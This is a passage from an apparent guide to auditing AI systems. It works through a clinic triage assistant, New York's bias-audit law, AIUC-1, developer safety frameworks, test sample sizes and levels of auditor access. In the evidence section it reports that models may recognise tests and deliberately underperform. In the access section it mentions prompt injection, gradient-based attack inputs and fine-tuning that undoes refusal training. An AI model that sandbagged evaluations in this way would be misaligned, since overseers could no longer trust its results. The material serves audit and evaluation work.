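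An exploratory inquiry has no criteria to measure against, so under ISAE 3000 it cannot support an assurance conclusion by itself, but it can show what the criteria should be. If the week with the nurses reveals that patients often mention chest pain at the end of a long message about a prescription, the board can require the test to include such messages.

### A statute with a formula

New York City's Local Law 144 sets specific audit criteria. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) calls it the world's first law to require companies to conduct and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city passed the law in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. It was still in force in August 2026, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026), two lawyers who reviewed the rules on AI in employment.

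The criterion is the calculation of an impact ratio. The auditor finds each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants that the hiring tool selects, and divides it by the highest selection rate of any group.

Suppose the tool selects 60 of 200 applicants from group A and 45 of 250 from group B:

- Group A's selection rate is 60 ÷ 200, or 30%.
- Group B's selection rate is 45 ÷ 250, or 18%.
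- Group B's impact ratio is 18 ÷ 30, or 0.60.

US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, under a guideline known as the four-fifths rule. The rule is not the legal definition of discrimination, and the agency that enforces federal employment discrimination law calls it "merely a rule of thumb". To reach 0.8, the tool would have to select 60 people from group B (24%) instead of 45.

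The employer may nevertheless keep using the tool, because Local Law 144 has no pass mark. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, confirms in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that employers need not take any specific action on the results. They must commission the yearly audit, publish a summary of it and tell candidates that they use the tool. The summary must include the number of applicants, the selection rates, the ratios, the source of the data and the number of people whose group is unknown. Other laws still forbid discrimination, and a low published ratio could help someone bring a claim under them.

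Some tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median, whatever cutoff the employer uses. If two groups of 200 applicants each have 100 people above the median, the ratio is a perfect 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 come from one group and 4 from the other, the interview rates are 8% and 2%. That gives a ratio of 0.25 for the decision that matters to applicants, and the law does not require anyone to calculate it.

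The employer also has some control over whether the law applies. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law applies if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. Fisher Phillips, another law firm, points out that an employer whose managers play the predominant role in the decision can properly say that the law does not cover it. An outsider who finds no audit on an employer's website therefore cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

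### What the New York audits contained

Wright and colleagues found 13 different audit reports containing 386 impact ratios, 96% of which were above 0.8. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues later spent hundreds of hours searching for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit, although an industry report estimated that more than 98% of them use software to track applicants.

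In the larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is consistent with the 96% figure because one audit can contain dozens of ratios. Four per cent of 386 is about 15 low ratios, or slightly more than one for each of the 13 reports. All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found came from comparing applicants by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone.

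Many of the figures were unreliable. By definition, an impact ratio cannot exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained one that did, generally because auditors disagreed about which group to compare the others with. In 16% of the reports, the auditors used test data, for which DCWP sets no requirements. At least one of these auditors generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores don't systematically favor any group, so they tend to produce good ratios even for a tool that discriminates.

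Missing data caused wider trouble. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and auditors leave these people out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much that could matter by supposing that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. If *x* is the number of unknown applicants, the group's true selection rate lies between these limits:

**selected ÷ (applied + *x*)** and **(selected + *x*) ÷ (applied + *x*)**

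In the example above, the published ratio of 0.60 does not show the uncertainty caused by applicants who did not state their group. Suppose there were another 50 such applicants, all from group B. If the tool rejected all of them, group B's rate would be 45 ÷ 300, or 15%, and its ratio would be 0.50. If the tool selected all of them, the rate would be 95 ÷ 300, or about 32%, and the ratio would be 1.06, which would make B the favoured group.

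By this method, 70% of the ratios in the published audits could really have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants were distributed like the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

Readers also had trouble telling whose hiring an audit described. Employers may pool their data, and an employer using a tool for the first time may rely on an audit that includes none of its own data. Gerchick and colleagues found some identical results in reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington for tools from the vendor HireVue. They suspect that the reports were based on the same analysis.

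### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review calling DCWP's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective". DCWP relied mainly on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff rang the city's helpline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law.

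The Comptroller's staff also checked DCWP's review of 32 companies that had published audits. DCWP had found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and how companies had posted the results.

A gap that large raises doubts about reliability, the third of the ISAE 3000 tests. DLA Piper reports that DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, so some of the gap probably came from lack of effort. Because all 32 companies had published something, the comparison does not show how many others should have published an audit and did not.

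DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to depend on complaints. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and had produced a fifth of the reports Gerchick and colleagues collected, so they have an interest in stronger enforcement.

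### Standards for the organisation and for the product

An organisation with no statutory formula to follow can take its criteria from a published standard. An audit against ISO/IEC 42001 examines the organisation's processes and does not test the assistant. ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for certifiers, should make their certificates more comparable.

ICAEW does not consider ISO/IEC 27001, the equivalent standard for information security, a suitable criterion for assurance by itself. It says the organisation should first convert the standard into specific objectives of its own, and the same seems to apply here. For the clinics, a general requirement to monitor AI systems might become "a senior nurse reviews every missed emergency within one working day", which an auditor can check against the records.

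AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, includes technical tests of the product. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that insures AI agents, launched the standard in 2025. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes more than 50 controls in six areas, with yearly audits and quarterly technical retests. The tests cover problems such as made-up answers, leaked data and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the text an agent reads. ElevenLabs, a voice AI company with the certificate, reports that its agents underwent 5,835 tests across 14 risk categories.

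A buyer may want AIUC-1 alongside SOC 2, an older kind of report in which an accountant examines a service company's general controls. AIUC-1 covers risks specific to agents, which SOC 2 does not. If the supplier of the clinics' assistant held both, along with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the clinics would have evidence about its general controls, its product and its management of AI. That evidence might still not cover missed emergencies, so the clinics should check specifically for a test of whether the assistant misses them.

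Zeltser sees several weaknesses in AIUC-1. The standard does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which of its products to submit, and with which tools and data. The vendor also chooses the auditor. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that the certificate makes available. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC's team also helps the vendor fix gaps before testing, which looks like what accountants call a self-review threat.

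AIUC's founders answer that they would lose money if certified agents caused losses, because they insure those agents. This argument is reasonable for harms that lead to insurance claims, but weaker for harms that nobody notices or that the policy excludes. Zeltser advises asking exactly which agent, model version and data flows the audit covered, and requesting the results of the latest quarterly retest.

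### A developer's own safety framework

The largest AI developers also write criteria for themselves. By May 2025, 12 companies had published safety frameworks, which describe how they will keep catastrophic risks from their models at an acceptable level. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) explains how an outsider could check whether a company follows its framework. A company can pass this compliance review with a framework that is too weak. The paper treats that problem as a matter for a separate adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework would control the risks if the company followed it perfectly.

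Homewood and colleagues offer three ways to turn a framework into something a reviewer can check:

1. Grade each commitment as the company wrote it. This is cheap and easy to follow, but if the commitment is vague, the grade depends on who gives it.
2. Break each commitment into controls, then test a random selection. If the company promises to keep its safety case (its argument that a model is safe enough) accurate after release, the controls might include two named monitors, a quarterly review of threats and a meeting after every release.
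3. Grade how mature each process is on a five-level scale. A company that promised to forecast dangerous capabilities would score at the bottom if it made few forecasts or none. It would reach the third level, a common target, if it made them consistently and used them in its decisions.

The controls are the easiest of these to audit, but a company could appoint both monitors, hold every meeting and still have an inaccurate safety case. A reviewer should therefore also read the safety case and compare it with what has happened since release.

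Vague promises cause trouble under any of the three methods. The first version of OpenAI's framework described its risk thresholds as "speculative", and Anthropic's 2025 framework said the company "may" ask outside experts for advice, a promise that no conduct could break. Homewood and colleagues recommend replacing such wording with a duty that applies under a stated condition, so that the company says when it will consult experts.

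The company can also change its criteria. Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that it abandons many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. A reviewer using the new version could therefore pass a decision that the old one would have forbidden. A leader of the rewrite replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always reserved the right to revise its commitments, but accepts that it was responsible for giving some people a different impression.

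GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it will not honor. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Both points seem fair, and they are reasons for a reviewer to name the version of the framework and tell readers what has changed since the last review.

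Anthropic says an April 2026 revision to its policy lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. This makes it harder for Anthropic to pick a friendly reviewer, but the company still writes the policy.

### How criteria go wrong

People may choose a criterion because it is easy to pass. If the clinics tested only messages containing the word "emergency", for example, the assistant would probably do very well. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor who declared that hiring tools had "passed" even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. They could not find a published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. The board can guard against this by asking what a bad assistant would score and rejecting any criterion that it would pass.

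The danger is greater when the audited organisation writes the criteria, as AI developers do in their safety frameworks and platforms sometimes do under the Digital Services Act. The organisation has to be involved because it knows its product best, but the people a failure would harm should also have a say. ICAEW suggests that auditors consider consulting the users before accepting criteria written for a particular job. At the clinics, that could mean asking nurses and patients which misses they would consider unforgivable.

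A criterion can also be sound and still leave out the main harm. Local Law 144 covers race and sex but not age, disability or pregnancy. A hiring tool that rejected everyone over 50 could have a perfect impact ratio in every category the law covers. The employer could truthfully publish the result, and many applicants would take it to mean that the tool was fair.

Supporters of narrow criteria can reply, with good reason, that such criteria at least produce comparable results. Gerchick and colleagues could analyse 116 audits together only because the law had prescribed the same basic calculation for all of them. If each employer had published an essay about fairness instead, nobody could have counted the low ratios or worked out what the missing data might hide. Bogen adds that even a flawed measurement can help a regulator decide where to investigate.

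But a shared formula makes results comparable only if auditors apply it the same way to similar data. The New York auditors did not agree on the comparison group, and some used invented applicants. Agreement can be hard to reach even in a single case. Bogen describes how the lender Upstart and the monitor examining its lending model could not agree on how to allow for statistical uncertainty when comparing that model with a less discriminatory alternative.

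The clinics can combine a narrow test with a broad inquiry. They can fix the 99% threshold before anyone sees a result, as Bogen recommends, and also pay a nurse to spend two days reading ordinary conversations for problems that nobody put on the list. The auditor should report the nurse's findings separately, since there is no threshold for them to pass. If the nurse notices the assistant telling patients to double a dose, the board should not release the assistant just because it caught 99% of the emergencies.

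## Working out what evidence exists and how much is enough

Once the board has set the 99% threshold, the auditor has to find out what evidence could show whether the assistant meets it. The clinics may have old test results, engineers who remember how the assistant behaved, and an archive of messages that patients sent before the assistant existed. These sources differ greatly in value, and even together they may not be enough.

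### Quantity and quality

Accountants call the quantity of evidence its sufficiency and the quality its appropriateness, terms that come from the international standard on evidence in audits of company accounts. The Irish audit supervisor's version, *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (IAASA, 2023), divides quality into relevance and reliability. Evidence is relevant if it bears logically on what the auditor wants to establish. Its reliability depends on its source and how it was produced. Auditors need more evidence when the risk is high and less when the quality is high, but more evidence may not make up for poor quality.

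Relevance can depend on the direction of the test. An auditor who suspects that a company has overstated its debts to suppliers can check the debts in its books. An auditor who suspects that the company left debts out has to look at unpaid invoices and later payments instead, because the missing debts won't be in the books. The clinics' alert log has the same limitation. Reading the alerts will reveal false alarms but not missed emergencies, which never produced an alert. To find those, somebody has to read the messages that the assistant did not pass on.

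In August 2026 the IAASB (2026) proposed revising the international standard to include a new definition of audit evidence and stricter requirements for judging whether information is relevant and reliable. Comments are due by 15 December, and the IAASB plans to finalise the text in the last quarter of 2027.

### What the auditor takes on trust

PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the American standard for auditing a company's controls over its financial reporting, ranks four ways of testing a control by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. From least to most, they are asking people about the control, watching it operate, inspecting documents and repeating the control independently (re-performance). The table extends that order to the evidence common in AI audits, starting with the kind that needs the most trust.

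| Evidence | What the auditor takes on trust | Example at the clinics |
|---|---|---|
| Written representation | That the signatory knows the facts and reports them honestly | The chief executive signs a statement that the assistant met the 99% threshold in every test |
| Interviews | Staff's memory and candour, though the auditor can ask follow-up questions | An engineer describes how the team tested the assistant |
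| Documents | That people did what the paper describes | A policy requires tests before every update |
| The developer's test results | That the tests were realistic and the developer reported all of them | A report gives the result for 300 messages |
| Logs | That the system recorded every event and nobody altered the record | Time stamps show when each alert arrived |
| Re-performance | That the original test was worth repeating | The auditor sends the same 300 messages again |
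| New tests by the auditor | That the version under test is the one patients will use | The auditor writes new messages and sends them |

A signed statement is still useful because it commits management to a position. IAASA's *ISA Ireland 580* (2022) says that such written representations are necessary evidence but never sufficient on their own. It adds that the auditor may also treat management's refusal to sign one as evidence.

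The order has exceptions. An engineer's honest account may be more reliable than a log that anyone can edit. A policy written last week for the audit is weaker evidence than the minutes of a meeting held a year ago. Watching people work shows only what they do at that moment, and nurses may answer alerts faster while an auditor stands beside them.

When the clinics supply data, the auditor must also check that it is accurate and complete. At 1,500 messages a day, a 30-day archive should hold about 45,000 messages. If it holds 38,000, the auditor needs to know who removed the other 7,000 and whether any were emergencies.

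Different sources that agree give more assurance than any one of them alone. If they conflict, the auditor has to do more work to find out why. For example, a manager might report that nurses see every alert within two minutes, while the complaints file contains a letter from a patient who waited six hours.

A walkthrough is a cheap way to combine several kinds of evidence. In a financial audit, the auditor follows a single transaction from its origin to the financial records, questioning staff and inspecting documents along the way. At the clinics, the auditor could follow one message from a patient's phone to a nurse's screen. If the alert system were sending warnings to an inbox nobody reads, the walkthrough would reveal this before anyone had paid for 300 tests of the model.

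### Good design and a record of working

A control is something an organisation does to prevent or catch errors, such as the rule that a senior nurse reviews every missed emergency within one working day. An auditor can assess the control's design by asking whether it would work if everyone followed it, and its operation by asking whether people have followed it and were competent to do so. A well-designed control can still fail in operation, for example because the senior nurse is on holiday.

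According to the Journal of Accountancy, every SOC 2 report contains management's statement about the design of its controls and an accountant's opinion on that statement, but only some reports also cover how the controls operate. *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports*, a guide from the accounting firm Wolf & Company, explains that a Type 1 report does not assess whether the controls operated effectively. A Type 2 report does, over a period that is commonly 12 months but can range from six to 18. The guide suggests that customers who receive a Type 1 report ask why the company chose it and whether a Type 2 will follow.

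The PCAOB says that testing a control over a longer period, or closer to the date of the conclusion, gives more evidence. A control can still count as effective even if it occasionally fails. Auditors need less evidence to conclude that a control doesn't work than to conclude that it does. For example, if a control depends on a nurse's reviews and the nurse skipped four of the last five, the auditor can conclude that it doesn't work without testing further.

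A system that hasn't launched has almost no operating record. Gomez and colleagues list the evidence an auditor would want at five phases of an AI system's life, and logs of real use and reports of real incidents come from the phase after deployment. A short pilot would add only a little evidence. The 99% threshold allows one miss a week, so at that rate a two-week pilot would give the senior nurse about two misses to review.

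Some controls have a history before launch because the clinics use them during development. The auditor can check whether engineers tested each earlier version before installing it, or whether anyone has ever stopped a release. Gomez and colleagues suggest looking for documented occasions when a developer's safety framework halted or changed a decision. Finding none may mean that nothing went wrong or that the framework has no influence. For controls that have never run, the auditor can arrange a drill, such as planting ten made-up misses and seeing what the nurse does. A drill shows that the staff can carry out the review, but not that they will keep doing it when they are busy.

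Evidence can also disappear before the auditor arrives. In an example audit finding by Gomez and colleagues, a company had deleted the conversations needed to investigate an incident because its normal retention period had expired. The auditor should ask the clinics on the first day to keep the relevant records, including the results of failed tests.

### The audit as a hypothesis test

Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test, which gives "enough" evidence a precise meaning. The auditor starts with a presumption, called the null hypothesis, and rejects it only if the evidence would be very unlikely if the presumption were true. As in a court, whoever wants to overturn the presumption bears the burden of proof.

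An auditor could presume that the assistant meets the 99% threshold or that it does not. Suppose the auditor sends it 300 realistic emergencies and will accept a 5% chance of wrongly abandoning the presumption. An assistant that misses exactly 1% of emergencies would miss three of the 300 on average. It has about a 5% chance of missing none and a 3% chance of missing seven or more. The results then work out as follows:

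| Emergencies missed out of 300 | If the auditor presumes compliance | If the auditor presumes non-compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pass | Pass |
| 1 to 6 | Pass | Fail |
| 7 or more | Fail | Fail |

With between one and six misses, the evidence is inconclusive, so the outcome depends on which presumption applies. The clinics' own result of nine misses fails under either presumption.

The choice of presumption also affects how much evidence companies volunteer, because a company presumed compliant has little reason to supply data that might prove otherwise. Cen and Alur point out that New York's hiring law does not specify a presumption, and that presuming compliance would encourage employers to release as little historical data as possible. If noncompliance were presumed, an employer would want to supply enough data to clear its name.

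New York's requirement that an audit be "statistically significant" causes another problem. A statistical test can reject a presumption but never confirm it. If the auditor presumes that a hiring tool is fair, and it is, collecting more applications will not produce a significant result except by accident. It would therefore make no sense to require employers to keep adding data until the result is significant.

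The auditor can wrongly pass a system or wrongly fail it. When the auditor presumes non-compliance, the 5% tolerance limits the chance of a wrong pass and corresponds to detection risk in the audit risk model. The sensible presumption depends on which error does more harm. A court deciding whether to punish the clinics should probably presume that they complied. The clinics' board, deciding whether to let patients rely on the assistant, should presume that it is not good enough until the tests show otherwise. The calculations below use the board's presumption.

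### How many clean tests are enough

The simplest rule is to pass the assistant only if it makes no mistakes. Let *p* be the miss rate that the auditor wants to rule out, and *a* the accepted chance of passing an assistant that bad. Such an assistant handles one emergency correctly with probability 1 − *p*, so it handles *n* in a row correctly with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor needs enough tests to bring that down to *a*:

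**(1 − p)ⁿ = a**

Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing gives the number of tests:

**n = ln(a) ÷ ln(1 − p)**

For a miss rate of 1% and an accepted chance of 5%, this is −2.996 ÷ −0.01005, or 298.1, which the auditor rounds up to 299. If the rule allows one or two misses, the auditor must also add the probabilities of those outcomes and use a computer to find the smallest *n* that keeps the total within the accepted chance.

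| Miss rate to rule out | Accepted chance of a wrong pass | Misses allowed | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0 | 59 |
| 1% | 5% | 0 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 0 | 2,995 |
| 1% | 12.5% | 0 | 207 |
| 1% | 50% | 0 | 69 |
| 1% | 5% | 1 | 473 |
| 1% | 5% | 2 | 628 |

For a 5% chance of a wrong pass, dividing 3 by the miss rate gives nearly the same number of tests without a calculator. Ruling out a miss rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many tests. At 15 emergencies a day, the clinics would need 200 days to collect 2,995 real ones. The tolerances of 12.5% and 50% are the detection risks from the earlier audit risk example, and accepting them saves 92 and 230 tests, respectively.

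Only emergencies count towards these totals. Suppose the assistant misses 5% of emergencies, five times the permitted rate, and the auditor reads 300 random messages that it did not pass on. The sample has only about a one in seven chance of including a missed emergency, because nearly all the messages are about prescriptions and appointments. An auditor who counted those messages as 300 successful tests would approve this dangerous assistant most of the time.

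The totals also apply to each claim separately. Ten messages each about heart attacks, strokes and suicide would satisfy the wording of the board's criterion but prove very little. To rule out a 1% miss rate for each, the auditor needs 299 messages about each, or 897 in all.

### Wrong fails and second chances

A rule that allows no mistakes will reject many good assistants. An assistant that misses 0.5% of emergencies, half the permitted rate, would fail the 299-message test about 78% of the time, and one that misses 0.1% would fail about 26% of the time. Allowing two misses in 628 messages cuts these failure rates to about 61% and 3%.

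*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) calculates the number of tests needed to limit both the chance of passing a system that fails too often and the chance of rejecting one whose true failure rate is about half the permitted rate. For the clinics, keeping wrong passes below 5% and wrong rejections below 20% would take about 1,950 emergencies, of which the assistant could miss up to 12. Testing with only 299 messages would cost the clinics less, but they would be more likely to reject a good assistant.

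The auditor has to choose the rule before seeing any results. Suppose the assistant misses one message out of 299, and the auditor then decides to continue to 473, where the table allows one miss. Each test by itself has a 5% chance of wrongly passing an assistant that misses 1% of messages, but giving the assistant this second chance raises the probability to about 7.6%.

Repeating the whole test is worse. If the clinics commission 299 new messages after each failure but don't improve the assistant, it has a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Cen and Alur warn that repeated audits raise the overall error rate even when each one uses new data, and that reusing old data undermines the statistics altogether. If the clinics reused the same messages, they could correct how the assistant handles the ones it missed and then pass without fixing the general fault. The auditor should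 ask how many times the clinics ran a test, and keep some messages the developers have never seen.

### How far a clean result should change anyone's mind

As the audit risk example showed, the share of passes that are wrong depends partly on how many of the tested systems were bad to begin with. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) isolates the test's contribution by calculating how much a clean result should change the odds that a system is bad, whatever the starting odds.

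AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, contains 520 tests. If a model passes all of them, the odds that it fails 1% of the time rather than 0.5% are divided by about 14. The odds that it fails 0.1% of the time rather than 0.05% are multiplied by 0.77, which is hardly any change. Kaur checked eight sets of safety tests in this way and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

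This is a reason not to rely on ever longer lists of questions to find rare faults. A skilled search can do better if it reliably distinguishes bad systems from good ones. In Kaur's illustration, a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One unsuccessful campaign then provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 ordinary test prompts for a harm that occurs once in 1,000 prompts. If the campaign also succeeded against 90% of safe models, an unsuccessful campaign would provide no evidence of safety, even though the success rate against unsafe models would be the same.

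Those percentages are invented, and an auditor will rarely know the real ones. The auditor can estimate them by planting faults in a few assistants and trying the method on those. If the red team can't find a planted fault, its failure to find one in the clinics' assistant shouldn't reassure the board.

### Correcting for graders and repeated runs

The formula assumes that whoever grades the tests notices every failure. Suppose the assistant writes a note to the nurse, and an automated grader, usually another language model, judges whether the note conveys the emergency. If the grader overlooks a fifth of the failures, an assistant that fails 1% of the time appears to fail only 0.8% of the time. The auditor has to put the apparent rate into the formula:

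**n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.008) = 373**

The grader's error rate is also uncertain. If the auditor gives it 20 notes that nurses have judged inadequate and it catches 16, the estimate is 80%, but a grader that catches only 60% of inadequate notes would catch at least 16 about 5% of the time. At 60%, the number of tests needed rises to 498, and it may be cheaper to have nurses read all 299 notes. A grader can also mark good notes as failures, which would make the assistant fail the test unfairly, so a nurse should at least check every failure the grader reports.

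The formula also assumes that the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one tells the auditor nothing about the next. Language models can give different answers to the same message, so testers often send each message several times. But if the assistant recognises a stroke in one run, it will probably recognise the same description in the next. Let *m* be the number of runs per message and *r* the correlation between them, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always agree. A common approximation for the number of independent tests is:

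**total runs ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)**

If the auditor sends 60 messages five times each and the correlation is 0.5, the 300 runs are equivalent to 300 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.5), or 100 independent tests. A clean result then rules out only miss rates above about 3%, rather than above 1%. If the auditor also uses the weaker grader, reaching the original standard would take 373 × 3, or 1,119 runs.

Sending 299 different messages once each is usually a better use of the same effort. Repeats are still useful for measuring how much the assistant's answers to the same message vary. The same correction applies to messages made by changing the names and ages in a few templates, because 300 versions of 20 stories may contain little more information than the 20 stories.

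### Why more tests cannot repair unrealistic ones

These calculations apply only to messages like the ones in the test. Suppose 10% of real emergencies appear at the end of a long message about a prescription, and the assistant misses half of them. It then misses at least 5% of all real emergencies, and those patients could go untreated. If the test contains no such messages, the assistant might still catch all 10,000 emergencies in a test, and the auditor could be confident that it misses fewer than 0.03% of emergencies like those tested.

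An auditor who knows the size of the gap can at least allow for it. If the assistant passes all 299 tests, but the tests cover only the kinds of emergency that make up 90% of real ones, the auditor must assume that it might miss all of the other 10%. The highest miss rate consistent with the evidence is then about 11%, and more test messages of the same kinds can never bring it below 10%.

Kaur lists resemblance to real use as a requirement separate from the number of tests. Success must also extend beyond the particular examples in the test. Owotogbe and colleagues make a related point about robustness, a system's ability to keep working when conditions change. An image classifier that copes with one kind of disturbance may not cope with others. Similarly, an assistant that handles spelling mistakes may fail when patients mix English and Spanish.

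Some models may behave differently when they recognise a test, and Kaur notes that they can deliberately underperform. If a model adopts one strategy for the whole test, its thousands of answers all reflect that decision, so adding questions reveals little more about how it will behave outside the test.

The best remedy for the clinics is probably to draw emergencies at random from the archive of patients' messages. Nurses have to find the emergencies by reading the archive, since a keyword search would select the easy cases. Made-up messages can fill gaps, especially for rare emergencies, but the auditor should report the results on those messages separately. The archive is also imperfect, because patients wrote to people and may write differently to a machine.

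### The evidence inventory

Before agreeing to the job, the auditor can list the evidence for each criterion on one line. The inventory below splits the clinics' criterion into parts and includes the rule about reviewing missed emergencies. The last line adapts a check from Gomez and colleagues, who suggest using cryptography to confirm that a developer released the same version it tested.

| Criterion | What exists | What someone must create | What is unavailable before launch |
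|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant alerts a nurse to 99% of emergencies within two minutes | Archived messages and the clinics' 300-message test | At least 299 realistic emergencies that two nurses have read, and a timed test of the whole alert system | The miss rate when patients know they are writing to a machine |
| It does so at any hour, in English or Spanish | Archived messages with the time and language of each | Enough Spanish and night-time emergencies to test separately | Delays and outages over months of real nights |
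| In testing, it misses no heart attack, stroke or suicidal message | Probably a few archived cases | 299 messages of each kind, to rule out a 1% miss rate for each | The miss rate among real cases |
| It raises an alert on no more than 5% of other messages | Thousands of ordinary messages | A run of the assistant on a random sample of them | False alarms caused by new habits among patients |
| A senior nurse reviews every missed emergency within one working day | The written procedure | A drill with made-up misses | A record of reviews over several months |
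| The released version is the tested version | The developer's version records | A digital fingerprint of the tested files and settings | A match with the system running on launch day |

The middle column mostly determines how much work the test takes. False alarms are easy to test because ordinary messages are plentiful, but nurses may need weeks to find or write 299 realistic messages describing strokes. If the board can't get that many, it can choose a higher miss rate to rule out, such as 5%, which takes 59 messages, provided it says so before the test.

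A larger budget cannot produce the evidence in the last column. Before launch, an auditor can draw conclusions about the design of the procedure for reviewing missed emergencies and the result of the drill, but not about whether the nurses will keep following the procedure. The clinics can record each review from launch day so that a later auditor has records to examine.

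## Settling what the reviewer may see and do

Other organizations hold much of the evidence an auditor needs, and the auditor can use it only with their permission. The clinic group holds the patients' messages, the alert log and the assistant's settings. The company that supplies the language model holds the model itself, and the clinics cannot grant access to it because they only rent it. An auditor who needs to examine both the clinics' records and the model must reach an agreement with both organizations, preferably before promising a conclusion.

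*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) borrows the terms black-box, gray-box and white-box from software testing and adds outside-the-box access, which covers information about how a developer built and deployed a system. The first three form a scale, and outside-the-box access can accompany any of them.

### Black-box access

With black-box access, the reviewer sends inputs to a system and studies the outputs. At the clinics, the auditor could send 299 made-up emergencies from a test phone and count the alerts on a nurse's screen. The auditor must be able to see that screen, because a sensible reply to the patient does not prove that the alert arrived.

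This is enough to estimate how often the assistant fails on messages like those in the test, or to refute a claim with one counterexample. Cen and Alur point out that the auditor can also test situations that have not yet happened, and repeat a test after the developer changes the model's design. For New York's bias audits, they doubt that an auditor who knows what the applicants are like needs stronger access, because the law concerns only outcomes.

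An auditor with black-box access cannot show that no message will make the assistant fail, since nobody can try every message. The auditor also learns little about why the assistant passes or fails. Suppose a keyword filter catches every test message containing "kill myself" before the model reads it. The assistant gets full marks, and the auditor never learns that the model would miss a patient who writes "I won't be here on Monday". Asking the model to explain its answers helps little, because language models' explanations tend not to match how they reached their answers, as Casper and colleagues note.

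Ordinary black-box access requires little from a developer beyond a test account and some computing power. The risk rises if the reviewer needs a "helpful-only" model, a version the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. A dishonest reviewer could use one to plan a cyberattack, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

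### Gray-box access

Gray-box access adds some internal information, commonly output probabilities. A language model writes by giving each possible next word, or piece of a word, a probability and then choosing one. If the assistant labels each message "urgent" or "routine", a black-box auditor sees only the label, while a gray-box auditor can also see that the model gave "urgent" a probability of 51% for one message about a stroke and 99% for another, so it nearly missed the first.

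Access to the model's probabilities also saves the auditor from repeating runs. A black-box auditor has to send the same message many times to learn that the model labels it "urgent" nine times out of ten, while a gray-box auditor can read that figure after one run. The gray-box auditor still needs to test just as many different messages.

For the clinics, logs and settings are probably more useful. The auditor can use them to trace last month's real emergencies through the filter, the model and the alert software, and find where any failed to get through. The auditor can also read the system prompt, which is the clinics' standing instructions to the model. None of this shows how the model arrives at its probabilities, and the auditor still has to check that the logs are complete.

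The risks of giving an auditor access depend on what the developer reveals. Outsiders can use output probabilities to work out details of a model's size and architecture, which its developer may want to keep secret. The clinics' logs contain medical details, so somebody has to remove names or supervise the auditor while they read them.

People define gray-box access differently. Charnock and colleagues include fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new examples, but Casper and colleagues class that as white-box. Brundage and colleagues list the raw scores behind the model's output probabilities alongside black-box access at their lowest assurance level. An access agreement should therefore name each permission instead of relying on the term "gray-box access".

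### White-box access

A reviewer with white-box access can inspect the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and its activations (the intermediate results it computes while reading a message). The reviewer can also calculate gradients, which measure how a small change in one number would affect the output.

Gradients let a white-box tester search for failures systematically, by calculating which changes to an input push the model most strongly towards a mistake. The resulting inputs often look like gibberish, so a black-box tester who guesses at wording would be unlikely to think of them. A reviewer who can fine-tune the model can also test whether it still contains dangerous information that it was trained to withhold, because a small number of new examples can undo much of that training.

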